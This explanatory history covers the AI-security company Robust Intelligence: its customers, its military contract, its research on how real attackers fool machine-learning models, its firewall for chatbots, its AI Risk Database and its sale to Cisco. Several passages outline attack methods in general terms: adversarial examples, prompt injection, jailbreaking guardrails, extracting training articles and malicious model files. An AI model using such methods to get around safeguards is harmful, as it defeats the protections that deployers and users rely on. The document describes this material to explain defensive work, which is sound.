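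None of these lists comes from a customer. The press probably got its names from the company, so the four lists that include PayPal are not four independent confirmations. But a company that publicly names PayPal or JPMorgan Chase for years risks a complaint if it has no relationship with them. Expedia and JPMorgan Chase have the best support, because Warner also describes how each sale came about. The evidence for Apple is much weaker, since only one of Oshiba's two nearly identical biographies includes it. IBM appears only in those biographies.

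The lists also leave out what each customer bought. Deloitte, PwC, IBM and NTT Data all advise other businesses on technology or run it for them. They may have used the software on their own models, used it on their clients' models, or recommended it to clients, and each of these would have brought in a very different amount of business.

Japan seems to have been an important market. Tokio Marine, NTT Data, Hitachi and Rakuten are all Japanese, as were two of the five customers on the company's March 2022 list. Oshiba grew up in Tokyo, which must have made selling in Japan easier. The company did not publish its sales by country, so the names give only a rough idea of how much Japan contributed.

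Boring Business Nerd also lists results that the company reported for its customers. According to the company, data science teams became 30 percent more productive, put twice as many models into production each year and took 80 percent less time to fix problems with models in use. Verifying that a model met the rules reportedly became three times cheaper and faster. The directory does not give the number of customers covered or the method of measurement. It also gives no starting numbers, so twice as many models could mean an increase from one to two or from fifty to a hundred.

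### What the US military bought

In March 2022 Robust Intelligence announced a contract "for up to $950,000,000" with the US Department of Defense. The department, since renamed the U.S. Department of War, described the award in its official notice, *Contracts For Mar. 18, 2022* (2022). The Air Force had given 23 companies, including Robust Intelligence, the right to compete for future orders for Joint All Domain Command and Control, a project to connect the different armed services through one network. The $950 million was a ceiling on spending, and the company acknowledged further down in its post that it would have to compete for orders.

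More than 100 companies were already competing, according to Defense Daily's *USAF Announces New Group of JADC2 Competitors*. Potomac Officers Club's *24 Companies Awarded Air Force ABMS Contracts* gives a guaranteed minimum of $1,000 per contract for an earlier group. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, records only $2,390 in commitments under the contract held by Geosite, one of the companies in that group.

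There is no public sign that the Air Force placed a substantial order with Robust Intelligence. There is also no public sign that the company won an award from the federal programmes that fund research at small businesses, or had a contract with the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. The claim that the Department of Defense was a customer therefore rests on customer lists, Oshiba's biographies and the profile Sequoia published, which mentions only "the US Government".

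The claim may still be true. Globes mentioned government agencies among the customers in December 2021, three months before the Air Force contract, so the company must have been referring to something else. Globes also reported that Singer's team had received an early grant from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, but a grant pays for research and does not make the agency a customer. The software could also have reached the government through In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology companies on behalf of US intelligence agencies and helps them adapt their products for government use. In-Q-Tel says it does not announce all its investments, and public contract databases leave out classified purchases, so an intelligence agency could have used the software without any public record of it.

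## Generative AI, security hires and the sale to Cisco

Hyrum Anderson, who unlike either founder of Robust Intelligence had made a career in computer security, joined from Microsoft in 2022 as a distinguished engineer, a senior technical post, and later became chief technology officer. According to Foresight Institute's *Hyrum Anderson*, he had directed research at MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Sandia National Laboratories, which work on defence for the US government, and at the security company Mandiant. He became chief scientist of Endgame, another security company, in 2015 and moved to Microsoft in 2020, according to The Org, a directory of company staff.

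Microsoft's AI red team attacks the company's own AI to find weaknesses before outsiders do. Foresight Institute credits Anderson with organizing the team and overseeing its first exercises on production systems. A biography on the bookseller Abbey's website names Ram Shankar Siva Kumar as the team's founder and Anderson as its leader. *Not with a Bug, But with a Sticker* (Siva Kumar, Anderson and Schneier, 2023) describes attacks on machine learning. As the title suggests, a sticker on a road sign can mislead an image model even if its code has no bugs.

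Expedia had bought the firewall largely for quality assurance, but hiring somebody with Anderson's record suggests that Robust Intelligence wanted to sell more to security departments. It hired Anderson before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, though its public wording took longer to change. Robust Intelligence's *Introducing the AI Risk Database* (2023) links to a blog post from December 2022 that still offers "machine learning integrity" and to one from February 2023 about "infusing security" into the routine work of running models.

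### How real attackers work

Anderson soon co-authored *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), which undercut part of the founders' early pitch. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argued that researchers had concentrated on sophisticated attacks that criminals seldom seem to need. Many researchers, like the founders in their loan experiment, have used gradients to fool models. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no case of a criminal using them this way.

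Their most direct evidence came from a security company's detector for phishing pages, which imitate the sites of banks and other businesses to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain scores to about 9,000 such pages. Apruzzese and colleagues found that the vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small sample of the rest, they found tricks that scammers have used for decades and no sign that the scammers had used gradients. But an adversarial example that fully fooled the detector would have been confidently scored as harmless, so it would not have been among the 9,000. The researchers conceded that they could not yet prove the claim in their title.

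Facebook's spam detection shows why gradients may be of little use even to a skilled attacker. It has four layers, each mixing learned models with other techniques, and few posts reach the neural networks at the bottom. An attacker without access to a model can estimate its gradients by trying many slightly different inputs and watching the answers, but the top layers block people who make many attempts. The system's response also comes late and depends on several layers, so a spammer may not know what gave a post away.

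"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" also describes a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector in as few attempts as possible. The winning team needed 320 attempts and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on what they knew about phishing. The third-placed team submitted its solution first, however, and the winners submitted theirs last. Researchers usually measure the effort behind an attack by the number of attempts, which leaves out the time people spend on it. Only three of the 88 papers on attacks and defences reviewed in the study gave a cost in dollars.

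Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, pointed out that the main expense in an attack is building a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving an obvious common mark, not calculating an adversarial example. He asked why a company should prioritize adversarial examples when so many ordinary attacks already get through.

This weakens the case for treating adversarial examples as an urgent business risk. Apruzzese and colleagues observed something much closer to an applicant rounding up their income than to the gradient-based attacks in the loan experiment. But phishing pages unlike the training data are an example of distribution shift, which Robust Intelligence also tested for. Apruzzese and colleagues also saw value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, which strengthens the case for putting a fairly simple firewall in front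 of a model.

Anderson's employer sold protection against adversarial examples, so it had some reason not to play them down. It still organized a webinar about *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, according to the paper's website. But a company whose firewall mostly catches simple errors might welcome the news that attackers use simple tricks. The paper's three main case studies cover only spam and phishing, and a fourth, in an appendix, covers malware detectors. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) extended the argument to software that detects network intrusions, but it relied on earlier work by Apruzzese rather than a new search for cases.

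Generative AI made simple attacks easier still, because anybody who can type can try to talk a chatbot out of its instructions.

### A new product in 2023

In January 2023 Singer took his staff to Las Vegas, partly to celebrate a contract they expected to sign with a large consulting and systems integration firm. While they were there, the firm's managing director of AI called him. According to Warner, who does not name the firm, the firm's chief executive had just returned from the World Economic Forum in Davos, where the main topic had been large language models, the generative models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The chief executive now doubted that Robust Intelligence's software was still relevant.

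Singer told Warner that the other customers were all "on hold" too, because they did not want to spend money on non-generative AI and did not yet know what they would build instead. He probably meant that they had paused new spending, since Expedia still had to predict who would book a hotel. When MITRE (2023) announced a joint project with Robust Intelligence that August, the company's description of itself still named Expedia, JPMorgan Chase and Deloitte as clients.

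Singer gave two engineers under Oshiba six weeks to build a prototype of a firewall for generative AI. The company then released a new version every six weeks, adding tests, protections and staff each time, and within six months everybody worked on it. If the work began soon after the phone call, the prototype would have been ready by about mid-March and the whole company working on it by August. That timeline fits the public record: BigDATAwire's *Robust Intelligence and MongoDB Partner to Secure Generative AI and Enterprise Data* (2023) reported in October that the company was offering the firewall together with a search tool from MongoDB, a database company.

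The first paying customer for the new product was a Fortune 100 company that Singer met at a Cisco conference. It agreed to a pilot, which exposed major weaknesses in the company's system, and it extended its contract at once. Robust Intelligence also learned that customers often fine-tuned models, training them further on their own data to make them more accurate or cheaper to run, and that this could make the models less safe.

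Robust Intelligence had competition in this market. VentureBeat's *Is it time to shield AI with a firewall?* described a similar product, Arthur Shield, from a company that already sold software for monitoring models.

### Checking prompts and answers

The new product kept RIME's division between testing before production and a firewall afterwards, and the test results could still shape the firewall's rules. Robust Intelligence's *Protect your AI applications with AI Firewall* lists four kinds of failure that the software looked for:

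- Abuse: hate speech, sexual content, disinformation or malicious code.
- Privacy: the release of personal details or confidential company data.
- Integrity: false statements, and answers that are off topic or against the customer's policy.
- Availability: requests that overload the system or drive up its computing costs.

Suppose an insurer's chatbot answers customers using passages from its policies. The firewall checks each prompt for prompt injection, an attempt to slip in instructions that override the insurer's own. It can also stop customers from entering personal details that the insurer does not want to receive, an option Cisco still advertises. If the prompt passes, the model writes an answer, and the firewall checks that for abuse, personal details and factual errors. If the answer promises to pay for flood damage that the policy excludes, the firewall can compare the two and block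 the answer. But if the policy document is out of date, an answer that repeats the old terms will pass.

Screening text is much harder than checking a row of data. Each column in a table has a fixed meaning, so a simple rule can flag an age above 97, but people can phrase the same request in a prompt in any number of ways. Simple rules can still catch some things fairly reliably, such as payment card numbers, which have a standard format and a check digit. A sentence that reveals somebody's illness has no such format, and a question about a fatal dose may come from a nurse or from someone planning a poisoning. For such cases, a firewall generally needs a model trained on examples, which will also make mistakes. Robust Intelligence kept its checks up to date with examples of failures that it generated automatically or collected from other sources.

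Customers also had to make more decisions themselves. An age of 1985 is clearly wrong, but a games company and a children's hospital will disagree about what language is acceptable, so Robust Intelligence let customers set their own limits. Errors also became harder to correct. The old firewall could replace a suspect age with the most common one in the data, but there is no similar substitute for a false statement about flood cover.

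A model's answers can also reveal what it learned in training. According to Warner's profile for Sequoia, Robust Intelligence was invited in 2024 to advise on The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, and the company's team found that people could extract complete articles from models like ChatGPT. Warner does not say who invited the company.

The company's researchers found ways around Nvidia's guardrail software and the safety restrictions of leading language models. In 2025 Singer told Harvard Magazine that nobody would ever fully solve such problems, since methods of attack develop along with the technology.

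### The AI Risk Database

A firewall checks what goes into a model and what comes out, but not whether the model file itself is dangerous. This matters because many companies download free models published by others. In March 2023 Robust Intelligence released the AI Risk Database, a free website where developers could look up such models before using them. Anderson was one of its creators. The database covered more than 170,000 models at first and more than 260,000 by August, according to Robust Intelligence (2023).

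Some file formats for AI models can carry commands that run on a user's computer when the user opens the model. The company scanned files for such commands and found unsafe or vulnerable components in dozens of collections. Every unsafe command it had found so far appeared to be harmless or intended for research or demonstration, and the company had added some of them itself. The scan therefore showed a possible route for attackers without showing that any were using it.

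The database also scored models on security, fairness and how well they performed after ordinary changes to their inputs. It graded them relative to one another, so a good score did not mean that a model was safe. The company promised test results for over 170,000 models in its announcement, but it tested only models whose publishers had named a dataset that it could find, so probably fewer had real test results.

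Half of the image classifiers in the tests failed 38 percent of the checks that used simple changes, such as higher contrast or a mirror image, and half failed 40 percent of the deliberate attacks. These are different tests, so the comparison is rough, but it fits Anderson's view that a model can fail without a sophisticated opponent. Some of the simple changes can also change the correct answer. The mirror image of a left-turn sign is a right-turn sign, so a model that changes its answer would be correct.

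In August 2023 the company began working on the database with MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. They published an open-source version and planned to eventually host it alongside ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI. Researchers at Indiana University worked on a tool to look for known vulnerabilities in the source code behind published models.

Anderson wanted the AI Risk Database to become "VirusTotal for AI", according to OODA Loop. VirusTotal is a website that scans suspicious files with antivirus programs from dozens of companies. The database began with automatic reports from Robust Intelligence's own software and invited others to contribute, so its value as an independent check would depend on how many did.

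### Why Singer sold

Cisco was already an investor when it bought the company. SiliconANGLE's *Cisco snaps up AI model and data security startup Robust Intelligence* (2024) reported that Cisco's venture arm had invested "a couple of years ago", which suggests about 2022. Kovacs, in *Cisco to Acquire AI Security Firm Robust Intelligence*, mentioned this investment separately from the $44 million in announced rounds, which makes an unannounced round more likely.

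Cisco (2024) announced the purchase on 26 August and reported it complete on 24 September, so the later Cisco page that dates the completion to October is probably mistaken. Cisco (2024) also listed the purchase among those it closed in its first financial quarter, but that quarter ran until 26 October, so the listing is consistent with either month.

Singer told Warner that language models were growing faster than his company could, and that he needed a larger partner to have the effect he wanted. He accepted Cisco's bid after receiving three others. Cisco makes much of the equipment that carries internet traffic, and it planned to build the firewall into its networking and security products, where it could check customers' AI traffic. The firewall would then reach far more companies than Singer's sales team could. Money presumably mattered too, since some investors had been waiting for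 a return since 2019, but a profile published by one of them was unlikely to emphasize it.

Cisco bought Robust Intelligence as part of an expansion in security, which SiliconANGLE attributed to customers moving work to the cloud and buying less networking hardware. Cisco had recently paid $28 billion for Splunk, which sells software for security and for monitoring computer systems.

### What Cisco paid

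Cisco did not disclose the price, but Warner gives it as $400 million. *Cisco to acquire Yaron Singer's Robust Intelligence to enhance AI security*, published by Calcalist's English-language site CTech, reports that the company was valued at over $200 million in its last funding round. Warner's figure would be up to twice that.

Cisco's accounts are hard to reconcile with a price of $400 million. Cisco's *Form 10-Q* (2025), a quarterly report to the US financial regulator, gives a total purchase price of $293 million for all the acquisitions Cisco completed in the nine months to 26 April 2025. These included two other security companies, DeepFactor and SnapAttack, whose purchase Cisco (2025) announced that May. The recorded price of Robust Intelligence must therefore have been below $293 million.

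The gap between $400 million and the $293 million that Cisco recorded is most likely pay for staff who stayed. Cisco had promised certain employees of the companies it bought extra money if they kept working there, and it records this as an expense, separately from the purchase price. These payments would have to exceed $107 million for Robust Intelligence alone, which is a lot for a small company but possible if the buyer badly wants to keep its specialists. Across all its acquisitions, Cisco's expense for such payments was $735 million in the nine months, though much of that was probably for Splunk. Cisco's earlier stake is unlikely to explain the gap, because the $293 million equals the full value that Cisco recorded for everything it acquired. So $400 million may well be the total that Cisco offered, including these payments, rather than the purchase price in its accounts.

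Cisco seems to have paid mainly for the technology and the people who had built it. In the same report, it valued the technology from all three acquired companies at $105 million and their customer relationships at only $16 million. It recorded $193 million as goodwill, the part of a price that a buyer cannot assign to particular assets, which can include the value of a skilled team. These figures were preliminary, and the value of customer relationships is an estimate of what existing customers will bring in later, not a measure of annual sales. Still, $16 million for three companies is surprisingly little if Robust Intelligence alone had already made tens of millions of dollars in sales by early 2022, as Calcalist reported. Some of those customers may have left when the product changed.

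### The team at Cisco

Cisco used Robust Intelligence's technology in Cisco AI Defense, which it introduced in the financial year that ended in July 2025. The product finds the AI systems a customer's staff are using, looks for weaknesses in them and filters their prompts and answers. Cisco credits Robust Intelligence with a central part in Foundation AI, the Cisco group that develops AI models for security. In 2025, Harvard Magazine gave Singer's title as vice president of AI and security.

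Warner names BMW as a new client that wanted help securing the AI in a concept car. Cisco's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) gives a combined total of more than 2,000 customers for a group of new and updated security products that includes AI Defense and Cisco's network firewalls. AI Defense alone may have had anywhere from a handful of customers to several hundred or more.
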